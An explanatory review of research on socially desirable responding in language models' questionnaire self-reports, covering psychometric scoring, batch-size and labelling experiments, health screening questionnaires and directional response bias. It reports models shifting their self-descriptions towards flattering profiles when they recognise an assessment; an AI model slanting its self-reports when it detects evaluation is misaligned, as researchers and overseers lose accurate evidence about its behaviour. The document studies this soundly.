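# Socially desirable answers in language models' self-reports, and masking as a test for them

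## Socially desirable answers and the usual ways of catching them

Socially desirable responding means slanting answers about oneself towards what other people approve of, regardless of the truth. A job applicant who calls himself punctual may be punctual, or may just know what employers like to read. Personality psychology relies heavily on self-report questionnaires, and Paulhus and Vazire recount in *The Self-Report Method* that critics have attacked the method since the 1920s.

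Since the early 2020s, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chat assistants. A model's answers about its own traits, values, states or behaviour are called self-reports, and many researchers read them as evidence of what the model is like. These answers tend to be flattering. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) cites earlier findings of a strong prosocial or idealised bias. Because of how psychologists compute it, an ordinary questionnaire score cannot show why the answers are flattering.

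### From answers to a trait score

Most of these questionnaires consist of Likert items, which are statements rated on a scale, often from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The trait or value that an item is meant to measure is called its construct. The usual personality constructs are the Big Five: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood) and openness to experience. The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) measures them with 44 items, and a shorter version (BFI-10) uses ten.

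"I am kind to almost everyone" and "I am sometimes rude to people" are both statements about agreeableness. The second is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement with it indicates lower agreeableness. The scorer flips the answer before averaging, so on a five-point scale an answer of 2 becomes 6 − 2 = 4. Someone who answers 4 for kindness and 2 for rudeness therefore scores 4 on agreeableness. Trait scores on the BFI-44 are calculated the same way, with eight to ten items per trait.

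Reverse-keyed items guard against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. A respondent who marks 5 for both kindness and rudeness scores 5 and 1 once the rudeness item is reversed, which averages to the midpoint of 3. Paulhus and Vazire call balancing the key in this way the standard control. It works for acquiescence but not for social desirability, because a respondent who wants to look good can mark 5 for kindness and 1 for rudeness and score 5, the same as someone who really is kind and never rude.

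That overlap is normal. Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues (2024) report in *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* that answers indicating more of the trait were also more desirable for 87.5% of the items in one personality study and 94.5% in another. People generally approve of high scores on every Big Five trait except neuroticism, where they approve of low ones.

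### Two components, and what is left of them for a model

In 1984 the psychologist Delroy Paulhus, in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding*, ran a factor analysis on the desirability scales then in common use. Factor analysis looks for a small number of dimensions that could account for the correlations in a set of scores. Paulhus interpreted the two major factors as impression management and self-deception. Impression management is deliberately exaggerating, faking or lying for an audience. Self-deception is an honest but inflated view of oneself, which later questionnaires measure as self-deceptive enhancement, using items such as "My first impressions about people are always right."

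Comparing anonymous with public answers helps to distinguish impression management from self-deception. A further study in *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* made this comparison and found that scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose most in public. The paper recommended controlling for impression management in personality questionnaires, but not for self-deception.

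The two components do not separate cleanly. Guenole, Brown and Lim had 516 people complete a questionnaire measuring both, under instructions to answer honestly and under instructions to fake. Both scores went up under faking. People can evidently put on self-deceptive enhancement when asked, so a high score does not show that the respondent believes the flattering answer. According to Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding*, the latest instruments yield four measures by crossing awareness with content, which is either agentic (claims of competence and prowess) or communal (claims of being considerate and well behaved).

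Only part of this carries over to a language model. A researcher can observe which way a model's answers lean, on which kinds of content, and whether the lean grows when the prompt makes a test or an audience apparent, all without assuming that the model has a motive. But distinguishing between deceiving others and deceiving oneself assumes that the model has a view of itself, which it either misreports or gets wrong. A shift in answers does not establish that a model has such a view.

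Another, more mundane explanation for the shift is that post-training, the stage after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant, rewards helpful and inoffensive text. Okada and colleagues find the flattering answers unsurprising for this reason. They treat questionnaire scores as response tendencies under standardised prompts and decline to infer human-like dispositions from them. When applied to models, "socially desirable responding" therefore describes a pattern of answers without specifying its cause.

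### How human testing looks for it

The oldest method is the lie scale, a set of claims too good to be true. Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, built the best-known one because they distrusted the existing Edwards scale. Edwards had taken his items from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long clinical questionnaire. Many of the items described symptoms, so a student who denies sleeping badly may be trying to look good or may actually sleep well.

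Crowne and Marlowe looked instead for behaviour that the culture approves of but hardly anyone manages, as the MMPI's Lie scale had already done. Ten judges' ratings reduced 50 candidate items to 47, and an analysis of 76 students' answers reduced those to 33. Respondents earn a point for answering "true" to "I have never intensely disliked anyone" or "false" to "I like to gossip at times". A sample of 120 students averaged 13.72 points.

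A lie scale relies on base rates. The scorer doesn't know whether a particular respondent gossips, but nearly everybody does, so someone who denies it is probably giving a socially desirable answer. With people, this inference is reasonable but can be wrong. Seitz and colleagues cite several studies in which lie-scale scores partly reflected real personality, so some high scorers really are as nice as they say. Paulhus and Vazire advise against subtracting such scores from trait scores because this typically removes valid information along with the bias.

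For a language model, there is no known base rate for how often the socially desirable answers are true. Two Marlowe-Crowne items, about checking the car before a long trip and about table manners at home, don't apply to a chatbot. Another, "I have never intensely disliked anyone", might be true of it, for all anyone knows. A high score still shows that the answers lean towards social approval, but not that they are probably false.

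Instructed faking avoids the base-rate problem. The researcher gives the same inventory under two instructions, to answer honestly and to make the best possible impression, and measures the difference. This assumes that the respondent can follow both instructions and that the honest run provides a usable baseline. If the "honest" answers are already near the top of the scale, faking can't raise them much, and the small difference looks like candour. Comparing answers given with and without real stakes partly avoids this problem. Griffith and colleagues, whose 2007 study Seitz and colleagues cite, retested job applicants anonymously and found that 30 to 50% had significantly raised their scores when applying.

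In a forced-choice format, the respondent chooses between statements instead of rating each one. If the choice is between "I am kind to almost everyone" and "I always finish what I start", and the respondent finds them equally flattering, the wish to look good can't decide the answer. Raters match the statements for desirability, but the respondent may not find them equally flattering. The method also assumes that the respondent has some other basis for choosing. A respondent without one will still pick an option, and the scorer will still get a profile.

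Researchers can also leave the questionnaire unchanged and compare people's answers with their behaviour. Paulhus and Vazire put the correlation between people's Big Five self-ratings and the pooled ratings of those who know them well at roughly .40 to .60. Agreement with measured behaviour varies more and tends to be modest. The comparison assumes that the trait shows up across situations and that the experimenter has picked behaviour that expresses it. A weak correlation can therefore result from flattering self-reports or a poor choice of behaviour, and researchers can't tell which from the correlation alone.

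### Why consistent answers need not be true

Researchers often defend a questionnaire score by its internal consistency, the degree to which the items of one scale rise and fall together across respondents. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the answers to item $i$, and $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. As the items correlate more positively, the variance of the total grows and alpha approaches 1. Ten items of equal variance that correlate at 0.3 on average already give an alpha of about 0.81.

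Alpha is calculated only from respondents' answers, not from what they are actually like, so any common cause of the answers will raise it, including a common distortion. Suppose everyone in a sample is equally kind but people differ in how much they flatter themselves. The kindness items will correlate and alpha will be high, but the scale will be measuring self-flattery.

The Marlowe-Crowne scale shows that answers can be consistent with one another even when they are probably false. Its makers chose desirable answers that are probably false, and in a sample of 39 students its internal consistency (by a formula equivalent to alpha for true-or-false items) was .88, since people who claim one improbable virtue tend to claim the others. Acquiescence can also raise alpha. Balancing the key improves a questionnaire, but Paulhus and Vazire point out that it lowers alpha, because items keyed in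 the same direction tend to correlate more highly than items keyed in opposite directions.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) raises the corresponding doubt about language models. Models give similar answers to items meant to measure the same construct, and other researchers have read this consistency as a sign of stable dispositions. It could equally come from a model's ability to detect that the items belong together.

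### Three things a model might recognise

"The model knows it's a test" can mean several things, and an experiment that removes one kind of knowledge may leave the others.

Assessment recognition means detecting that a test is under way, whether or not the model can identify which test. Salecha and colleagues (2024) provide the standard example. In Okada and colleagues' summary, models detected that they were being evaluated across Big Five inventories and shifted their answers towards the desirable profile.

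Instrument recognition means that a model knows a published questionnaire, its items or its scoring rules from its training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, show that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly identified an item as coming from the BFI-10. They then tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires. In one test, the models had to produce an item from only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. Their attempts had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real wording, about the same as a bare definition of the relevant trait (0.32), so the typical model showed little sign of remembering the text. GPT-5 scored 0.56. It also correctly filled in a blanked-out key word (such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved") in 79% of items, compared with an average of 39%.

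Knowledge of the scoring rules looked stronger. GPT-5's scores for the answer options were off by 0.01 points on average, compared with 1.6 for random guessing on a five-point scale. But this is weaker evidence of memory than the recall tests, because the prompt supplied the item, the options and the trait, and a competent reader could work out most of the scoring from those.

Construct recognition means identifying what an item measures from its text, which requires no memory of any questionnaire. When Han and colleagues gave models an item and the list of possible constructs, the average F1 score (an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect) was 0.94. They classify this result as memorisation, but anyone who understands the word "rude" can match "I am sometimes rude to people" to agreeableness without having seen the BFI. Song and colleagues blame the wording of established items, which contains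 explicit item cues (words that give away the construct or its approved answer). A new paraphrase may prevent a model from recalling the questionnaire but leave those cues in place.

In masking, the experimenter removes or disguises a cue in an item while trying to keep the item's meaning, then compares the answers with answers to the original item. A difference suggests that the cue affected the answers but does not show that the new answers are truer.

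Human testing offers a discouraging precedent for hiding the construct. Some tests use "subtle" items, whose purpose the respondent cannot easily guess. For example, one 49-item MMPI scale for alcoholism never mentions drinking directly and includes "My hardest battles are with myself". Most of the research that Paulhus and Vazire review found subtle items less valid than obvious ones. People also still guess what a test measures. High scorers on anxiety scales tend to assume that the test measures emotional honesty, while low scorers assume that it measures mental illness, so the two groups are in effect answering different questions. Masking is less drastic, since a masked item should still mean what the original meant. But every masking experiment has to solve the practical problem of removing the cue from a word like "rude" without losing its meaning.

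## Asking one question or twenty in the Big Five experiment

One kind of masking keeps the wording of every item but puts each question to the model in a separate conversation, so the model never sees the rest of the questionnaire. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, compared answers collected this way with answers to the same questions asked in batches. The preprint appeared in May 2024, and the journal PNAS Nexus published the paper later that year. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, but later studies still rely on the results.

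### The same items in different company

The questionnaire was a public-domain Big Five inventory with 100 items, 20 for each trait, rated on a five-point scale. The researchers split it into batches and opened a new chat session for each one, so a model answering one batch had no access to the others. The instructions resembled those for human participants, with an added request for exactly one number per statement. A full run took 100 sessions with one question per batch and five sessions with 20. The researchers averaged the results of 30 runs at each batch size.

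Each item is worded the same way at every batch size, so the cues within the items don't change. A larger batch gives the model more evidence that the items belong to a questionnaire, so batch size can be used to vary how readily the model recognizes an assessment. But a larger batch also lengthens the prompt, makes it clearer which traits are being measured, and exposes the model to its own earlier answers. Any of these could also change the scores.

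GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 when it was asked one question at a time to 2.02 when it was asked 20 at a time. Its scores on the other four traits rose by about 0.75 points.

To show how large these shifts are, Salecha and colleagues divided them by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. Neuroticism fell by 1.10 standard deviations, and the other traits rose by 1.22. If scores follow a normal curve, a person who starts at the average and gains 1.22 standard deviations ends up at about the 89th percentile. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Salecha similarly compared the effect to talking to an average person who, five questions later, is in the 90th percentile for extraversion.

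All eight models shifted in the socially desirable direction. The comparison across models uses batches of 10 questions instead of 20 and averages the size of the shift over the five traits.

| Model | Maker | Shift from 1 to 10 questions (points) | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 0.71 | 1.06 |
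| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Meta | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Meta | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The paper's abstract reports a shift of 1.20 standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3, but GPT-4's figure comes from batches of 20 questions and Llama 3's from batches of 10. This makes the gap look larger than it is, because the two models' shifts are almost equal when both get 10 questions at a time. The manuscript has other small flaws. A few figures differ in the second decimal place between the text and the captions, and it dates all the runs to August–December 2023, although the Claude 3 versions it lists have identifiers from February 2024.

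Within each company's models, the newer or larger one shifted more, but three companies and seven models are weak evidence for a general trend. Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the paper's authors, told Stanford HAI that the models had probably seen this behaviour in their training data and that reinforcement learning from human feedback had then implied it. (This part of post-training uses human preferences between answers to steer the model.) Salecha suspected the choice of training data. The experiment can't distinguish between these guesses because both Llama models were already tuned for chat and the researchers did not test the untuned versions.

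### Explanations the checks rule out

A model that has memorised a questionnaire might repeat the approved answers. To test this, Salecha and colleagues paraphrased the items by hand, and they found a similar shift. Verbatim memory is therefore an unlikely cause, though a paraphrased item can still contain the original's cues.

They also tried three ways of ordering the items: shuffling all of them, shuffling only within each trait, and keeping the original sequence. They varied temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1.2. Neither order nor temperature made much difference.

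A larger batch might simply make a model agree more, so the researchers tested for acquiescence separately. They used negations to rewrite the questionnaire so that every item was reverse-keyed. On this version, agreeing with everything would lower GPT-4's scores on the four approved traits. The scores still moved in the approved direction, by 0.37 points on average (0.54 standard deviations), about half the usual shift.

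If acquiescence accounted for the other half of the shift, a questionnaire with only positively keyed items should have produced a larger shift than the standard mixed one, at least on those four traits. Its average shift was slightly smaller, at 0.76 points (1.15 standard deviations). Negated sentences may work differently as items. Salecha and colleagues note that in human data, reverse-keyed items tend to form a statistical group of their own. Other experiments look more directly at directional response bias, the tendency to favour one end of the scale regardless of content.

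None of this showed up in the usual reliability statistics. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.8 for each trait and above 0.93 for all the items together, higher than the 0.7 that researchers usually accept.

### Recognising a personality survey

According to Salecha and colleagues, the shift occurs because the model recognizes, as the questions accumulate, that it is taking a personality test and adjusts its answers. To test whether models could recognize this, the researchers showed them a few randomly chosen items and asked where the items came from. With five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

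The researchers report that recognition seems to correlate with the size of the shift, but the correlation is loose. PaLM 2 recognised the survey more often than GPT-3.5 but shifted less (0.36 against 0.48 standard deviations). Claude 3 recognised it about as well as GPT-4 and Llama 3, but Opus, the larger of its two versions, shifted only about 60% as much as they did. Haiku shifted less than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, which both did poorly on recognition.

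Some of this mismatch may come from the measurements. The recognition figures are for five items and the shifts are for 10, and with 10 items PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 may recognise the test as often as the other models. Naming a questionnaire on request is also a different task from noticing one while filling it in. And recognition could be necessary for the shift without determining its size, if models differ in how they answer once they have recognised the test. Any of these possibilities would reconcile the explanation with the mismatch, but they also make recognition rates weaker evidence for it.

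Something besides recognition seems to contribute to GPT-4's shift. GPT-4 already identified the survey more than 90% of the time at five questions, but its shift still grew from 1.06 standard deviations at 10 questions to about 1.20 at 20. It may have identified the survey with more certainty as questions were added, or the extra growth may come from the other effects of a longer batch.

### One question with a label

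A better test gives the models more information about the situation without adding questions. The researchers explicitly told the models that they were completing a Big Five personality survey, then asked a single question. The answers again moved towards the socially desirable end. For GPT-4, being told this had roughly the same effect as being asked five questions at once.

The label result is the most informative in the paper. A model answering one labelled question has no neighbouring items to compare and no earlier answers to match, and its prompt is barely longer, so the shift does not require other items, earlier answers or a much longer prompt. Eichstaedt went further in the Stanford HAI interview, saying that the label result confirmed what was going on in the batches, because a model told about the assessment "catches on from the start".

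That is a bit too strong. The label shows that information about the test is enough to move the answers, but not that the same information moves them in an unlabelled batch, where several other things change as well. Another cause could produce a shift of the same size and direction. Still, if a model recognises the survey from five items over 90% of the time, and being told about the survey has about the same effect as five items, recognition is the obvious explanation for the early part of the shift, though less obviously for the rest.

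Besides indicating a test, the label "Big Five" identifies a family of questionnaires and, to anyone who has read about them, the five traits they measure. The result therefore can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from that of recognizing the particular questionnaire or the traits. A label that mentioned only an unspecified test would have come closer to separating them.

### Answers that influence each other

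A language model answers a batch of questions in order, and each answer becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next. A few flattering answers early in the batch could therefore make the later ones more flattering too, whether or not the model recognises that it is being tested.

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, measured how strong this pull can be. They gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, either asking each question with no history or letting the model see all the earlier questions and its answers to them. The models normally chose the neutral option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", only two or three times in 120 items. The researchers then falsely recorded that option as the answer to every previous question to see how the models would answer the next one.

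GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo went from two or three neutral answers to between 30 and 35. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched entirely to neutral answers. Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models still drew on some profile of their own, while the other two answered purely from the record. In all four models, earlier answers affected later ones.

This pull did not necessarily produce the shift towards approved answers. If copying were the main cause of the changed trait scores, the models that copied most should have changed most when the researchers restored the true history. In fact, the GPT models resisted the planted answers best, but their trait profiles differed most between the two conditions. A model that copies its own earlier answers may just stay close to where it started.

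The experiment also shows why answers given in one conversation look dependable. Sandhan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo take the questionnaire three times with the answer options in different orders. It gave the same rating all three times on 45% of the items when its earlier answers were left out of the conversation, and on 91% when they were included. Including earlier answers makes later ones more uniform, whether or not the earlier ones were right.

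Together with the label result, this suggests that, at least for GPT-4, information about the test can produce a shift without any earlier answers present, and that this shift is about as large as the one from asking five questions. The further growth up to 20 questions could come partly from answers reinforcing one another, but Salecha and colleagues had no condition that would measure how much.

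### Whether the single answers were candid

GPT-4's single-question neuroticism score, 2.87, is very close to the scale's midpoint of 3, and a trait score near the midpoint can come about in several ways. The score is therefore not enough to conclude that the single-question profile is GPT-4's honest one and the 20-question profile is made up.

GPT-4 may have consistently described a moderate character. It may instead have marked 3 for most items, because a lone statement about worrying gives a chatbot little basis for an answer. Or it may have marked high and low numbers without much regard to content, and such answers cancel out on a questionnaire with reverse-keyed items. The ratings of individual items could distinguish between these cases, but a trait average can't.

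If GPT-4's answers to single questions were noncommittal or haphazard, the larger batch would have prompted it to describe itself where it previously hadn't, rather than distorting a candid self-description. GPT-4 could have based its description on the assistant character rewarded in post-training, which would make the description look socially desirable even if the model had not inferred that it was being evaluated.

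Telling a model that it is completing a personality survey reveals that there is a test, but it also makes clear that the model should answer as something with a personality. Either effect would make the answer to one labelled question more definite and more flattering than the answer to one unlabelled question, so the label result doesn't rule out the second explanation.

GPT-4's extraversion score rose along with its scores on the other approved traits, which gives some reason to prefer the social desirability reading. An assistant's job requires patience and care but not sociability. If GPT-4 had merely begun to describe its trained character, its agreeableness and conscientiousness scores should have risen, but its extraversion score need not have. This evidence is only suggestive, since training may also make an assistant chatty.

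Asking questions one at a time does not remove every cue, because the item cues remain. The single-question condition has fewer cues, which is enough for a baseline in this comparison.

### Four health questionnaires

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, applied the batch comparison to four standard health questionnaires: the GAD-7 for anxiety, the PHQ-9 for depression, the AUDIT for harmful drinking, and the FANTASTIC assessment of general lifestyle. High scores are bad on the first three and good on the last.

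The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and o1. The two o1 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In April 2025, O'Malley ran each questionnaire 100 times with every item in a separate call and 100 times with all the items in one call. When a model refused to give a number, which sometimes happened with questions about self-harm and suicidal thoughts, he discarded the response and tried again.

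The prompt asked each model to imagine being "a random member of the public", so the answers are not self-reports, but they allow a rough comparison with real people. The table gives the mean score when items were asked one at a time, then the mean when the whole questionnaire was given at once.

| Questionnaire | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 | Human mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 (0–21) | 15.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.6 | 14.1 → 8.5 | 13.3 → 10.1 | 2.7 (men), 3.2 (women) |
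| PHQ-9 (0–27) | 17.5 → 5.6 | 13.5 → 7.3 | 14.6 → 8.7 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 2.7 (men), 3.1 (women) |
| AUDIT (0–40) | 2.5 → 5.2 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 13.1 → 10.3 | 11.7 → 7.2 | 3.8 |
| FANTASTIC (0–100) | 61.6 → 75.2 | 64.4 → 72.6 | 60.9 → 72.8 | 59.6 → 70.8 | 73.9 |

In 14 of the 16 combinations, the whole questionnaire produced significantly healthier answers. Both exceptions were on the AUDIT. GPT-4o's small improvement did not survive the correction for making 16 comparisons, and GPT-4o mini reported more drinking. GPT-4o mini also had the largest shift of all, a fall of nearly 12 points on the PHQ-9, or 3.4 human standard deviations. (The abstract of an earlier version, *Social Desirability Bias in Large Language Models Completing Health Screening Questionnaires* (O'Malley, 2026), put that shift at 1.3 standard deviations, but the published figure is the one that fits the data.)

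O'Malley also reports effect sizes of up to 8.6, measured in units of the models' own variation between runs. These are a poor guide to how much the shift matters. A model gives nearly the same answers every time, so even a modest change is many times larger than its usual variation. His 100 runs are more like testing one person 100 times than testing 100 people.

The single answers here described a member of the public with moderate to severe anxiety and depression, so they were not a neutral baseline. On the GAD-7 they averaged 1.9 to 2.3 per item, above the midpoint of the 0 to 3 scale. O'Malley considers whether models give middling answers when they lack context, but finds that this can't explain the whole pattern. On the AUDIT, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered single items near the bottom of the scale, while the o1 models scored well into the range for hazardous drinking.

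Another explanation is that seeing all the items may have made the models better at imagining an ordinary person. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the score was closer to the human mean in the table when the model saw the whole questionnaire, although the difference was tiny for GPT-4o mini on the AUDIT. The exception was GPT-4o on the AUDIT, where the score hardly changed. This explanation would also account for GPT-4o mini reporting more drinking, which social desirability can't explain.

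The comparison is crude, and O'Malley declined to test it statistically because the human samples come from particular populations and nobody knows what sort of person a model imitates when told to be a random member of the public. The human means also come from self-reports, so whatever people hide skews them. But if the task is to imitate a typical respondent, the more flattering answers were mostly more accurate.

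Better imitation explains the Big Five result less well. GPT-4's scores started near the middle of the scale, and larger batches of questions moved them to a profile that few people have. Movement towards approved answers describes both experiments, even if the causes differ.

O'Malley regards social desirability as the simplest explanation but says that his design can't establish it. A full questionnaire might also push a model towards a clinical style of writing, or mix positive and negative items so that the overall tone evens out. He had no labelled single-question condition and relies on the one from the Big Five experiment, which used a different kind of questionnaire and different models. He proposes surrounding the screening items with neutral filler to keep the prompt length constant, so that only the evidence of an evaluation varies.

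### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a like-for-like repeat of the Big Five batch experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. O'Malley's models all date from 2024, and he asks for replications with current models and with models from at least one other company.

The closest match is *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), in which researchers treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy patients and gave them psychiatric questionnaires. When given a whole questionnaire at once, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised the test and reported few symptoms, but Gemini did not. Symptom scores rose significantly when researchers asked the questions one at a time, according to The Decoder's *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests*. Some of Gemini's scores were extreme, including the maximum of 72 on a measure of trauma-related shame.

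The batch effect appeared again in two of the three systems, but under rather odd conditions. A therapy patient is expected to have something to talk about, so a model playing along would report symptoms unless something else in the prompt discouraged it. The high single-question scores may show how well the models played the role. The researchers describe the healthy answers as strategic, but the scores alone can't establish that the models were using a strategy.

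*GenPT* (2026) offers newer evidence on labels, though not on batch size. It compared questionnaire answers under a neutral prompt with answers under two explicit framings: a job interview in which the model should show its best self, and a confidential counselling room in which it should answer honestly. On questions about suicidal thoughts, the answers shifted systematically in the healthy direction. This shows that a sentence about the setting still moves answers on a sensitive subject. It doesn't isolate the effect of recognizing a test, because each framing also includes instructions on how to respond.

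More recent Big Five scores are available, but without a comparison between asking one question and asking twenty. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports averages from 20 runs of the Big Five Inventory for each of three OpenAI models. GPT-5 scored 4.69 on conscientiousness, against a human mean of 3.55, and 2.11 on neuroticism, against 3.04. Its openness and agreeableness scores were also well above the human means. On extraversion, GPT-5 scored 3.10 and GPT-4o scored 3.15, both slightly below the human mean of 3.18.

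That profile looks more like a conscientious assistant's than that of someone claiming every approved trait. It weakens the argument from extraversion for newer models, though some of the contrast with GPT-4 may come from using a different questionnaire. Asking GPT-5 the same items one at a time would show how much of its profile depends on seeing a questionnaire.

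## Answers that lean to one end of the scale

The main rival to social desirability as an explanation of models' flattering scores is directional response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item says. A respondent that tends to choose high numbers will look kind, diligent and sociable on a questionnaire where a high number always indicates more of the trait being measured. In June 2026, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff reported that this bias accounts for most of the differences between models on a standard personality questionnaire.

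### Agreeing with opposite statements

The first evidence came from personality tests on chatbots. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. The models often agreed with both an item and its reverse, claiming to be extraverted and introverted at once.

To measure this, the researchers flipped the answers to the reverse-keyed items, then subtracted the average for those items from the average for the positively keyed items. A consistent respondent gets a difference near zero, as did the average person in a sample of just over a million. The difference was 0.6 points on the five-point scale for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's difference was larger than that of 89% of the human sample, which is not statistically significant, but the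 differences for the other two models were significant.

### Four parts of an answer

A little algebra shows what reverse-keyed items can correct and what they can't. Suppose that an answer has four parts:

- $m$ is the midpoint of the scale.
- $t$ is the trait, measured as the distance from the midpoint that an unbiased answer would have.
- $d$ is desirability, the extra distance the answer moves towards what people approve of.
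- $a$ is directional bias, which is positive for a respondent who leans towards agreement (acquiescence) and negative for one who leans towards disagreement.

The answer $P$ to a positively keyed item and the answer $R$ to its reverse are then

$$P = m + t + d + a, \qquad R = m - t - d + a$$

Reversing an item's wording reverses the effects of both the trait and desirability on the answer. For example, disagreeing with "I am sometimes rude to people" is both the kind respondent's answer and the flattering one. Directional bias still pushes answers toward the same end of the scale.

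The assumption that $t$ and $d$ have the same sign usually holds for the questionnaires psychologists write. Kulas, Klahr and Knights (2019), in *Confound it! Social desirability and the "reverse-scoring" method effect*, examined 16 measures and found that an item's keying was associated with its desirability in 15 of them. The equations still work for neuroticism, where $d$ is negative because people approve of low scores.

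Half the difference between the two answers, and half their sum, are

$$\frac{P - R}{2} = t + d, \qquad \frac{P + R}{2} = m + a$$

Suppose a model answers on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, averaging 4.5 on the positive items and 2.1 on the reversed ones. Half the sum of these averages is 3.3, so $a = 0.3$. Half their difference is 1.2, so $t + d = 1.2$. The ordinary trait score flips the 2.1 to 3.9 and averages it with 4.5, giving 4.2, which is $m + t + d$. This score doesn't include the directional bias $a$, which balanced keying is meant to remove.

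But the 1.2 could be all trait ($t = 1.2$, $d = 0$), mostly flattery ($t = 0.2$, $d = 1.0$), or flattery from a slightly disagreeable model ($t = -0.3$, $d = 1.5$). All three predict answers of exactly 4.5 and 2.1. More items of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 1.2 but wouldn't show how to divide it between $t$ and $d$.

If the keying is unbalanced, some directional bias remains in the score as well. When a proportion $p$ of the items are reverse-keyed, the score becomes

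$$m + t + d + (1 - 2p)\,a$$

The model in the example would score 4.5 on a questionnaire with only positive items and 3.9 on one with only reversed items. The difference that Sühr and colleagues measured equals $2a$, so GPT-4's difference of 0.6 gives an $a$ of 0.3, the same as in the example. The other two models had an $a$ of about 0.75.

Perfectly balancing positive and reversed items removes directional bias completely only if the bias affects both kinds equally. *Measuring single constructs by single items* treats this as unlikely, partly because reversed items often contain negations. Balanced keying is still necessary, because $a$ cannot be estimated without items of both kinds.

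### Fifty-six models and two human samples

Meyer and colleagues used a version of this algebra that replaces $t + d$ with a single trait term. They tested 56 instruction-tuned models, which are models taught to follow requests during post-training. Forty-six had open weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary, including three Claude models and three GPT-5.4 models.

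The models answered the IPIP-NEO-300, a public-domain Big Five questionnaire with 300 items, and completed 24 measures of risk-taking. Some were self-report scales and others were tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. In the main condition, the researchers presented each item in a fresh chat, and the model had to choose one of the valid answers. For comparison, they used existing data from 20,993 people who had taken the personality questionnaire and 1,507 who had completed the risk measures.

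They treated each model as one respondent and correlated the average answer to positively keyed items with the average answer to reverse-keyed items. People who agree more strongly that they are kind usually agree less strongly that they are rude, so among people this correlation is negative. Differences in directional bias have the opposite effect, because they raise or lower both averages together. If trait and bias are independent and there is little random noise, the correlation $\rho$ is

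$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_a^2 - \sigma_{t+d}^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{t+d}^2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of directional bias across respondents and $\sigma_{t+d}^2$ is the variance of trait and desirability combined. Rearranging gives the share that comes from bias:

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{t+d}^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

The bias share was 81–90% for the models (correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8) and 9–16% for people (about −0.8 to −0.7). Models that agreed more with the description of a kind person also tended to agree more with the description of a rude one. Noise pulls both shares towards 50%, so the true gap is probably wider.

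Bias was smaller in more capable models but did not disappear. On an index of its average size, the open-weight models scored 0.48 and the proprietary ones 0.23, compared with 0.09 for the average human respondent. The human figure somewhat understates people's bias, because opposite leanings cancel out when thousands of respondents are averaged, while each model's bias counts in full. The variance shares don't have this problem.

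The sample also consists mostly of small models. The median size was 7.5 billion parameters, and Meyer and colleagues say that ten proprietary models are too few to analyze separately with standard statistical tests. The bias share among frontier models could be well below 81%.

Still, the choice of items changed the profiles of even the strongest models. The researchers scored each model once from the positive items and once from the reversed items, and the two scores differed substantially for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. A questionnaire designer could therefore make such a model look more or less conscientious by using only one kind of item.

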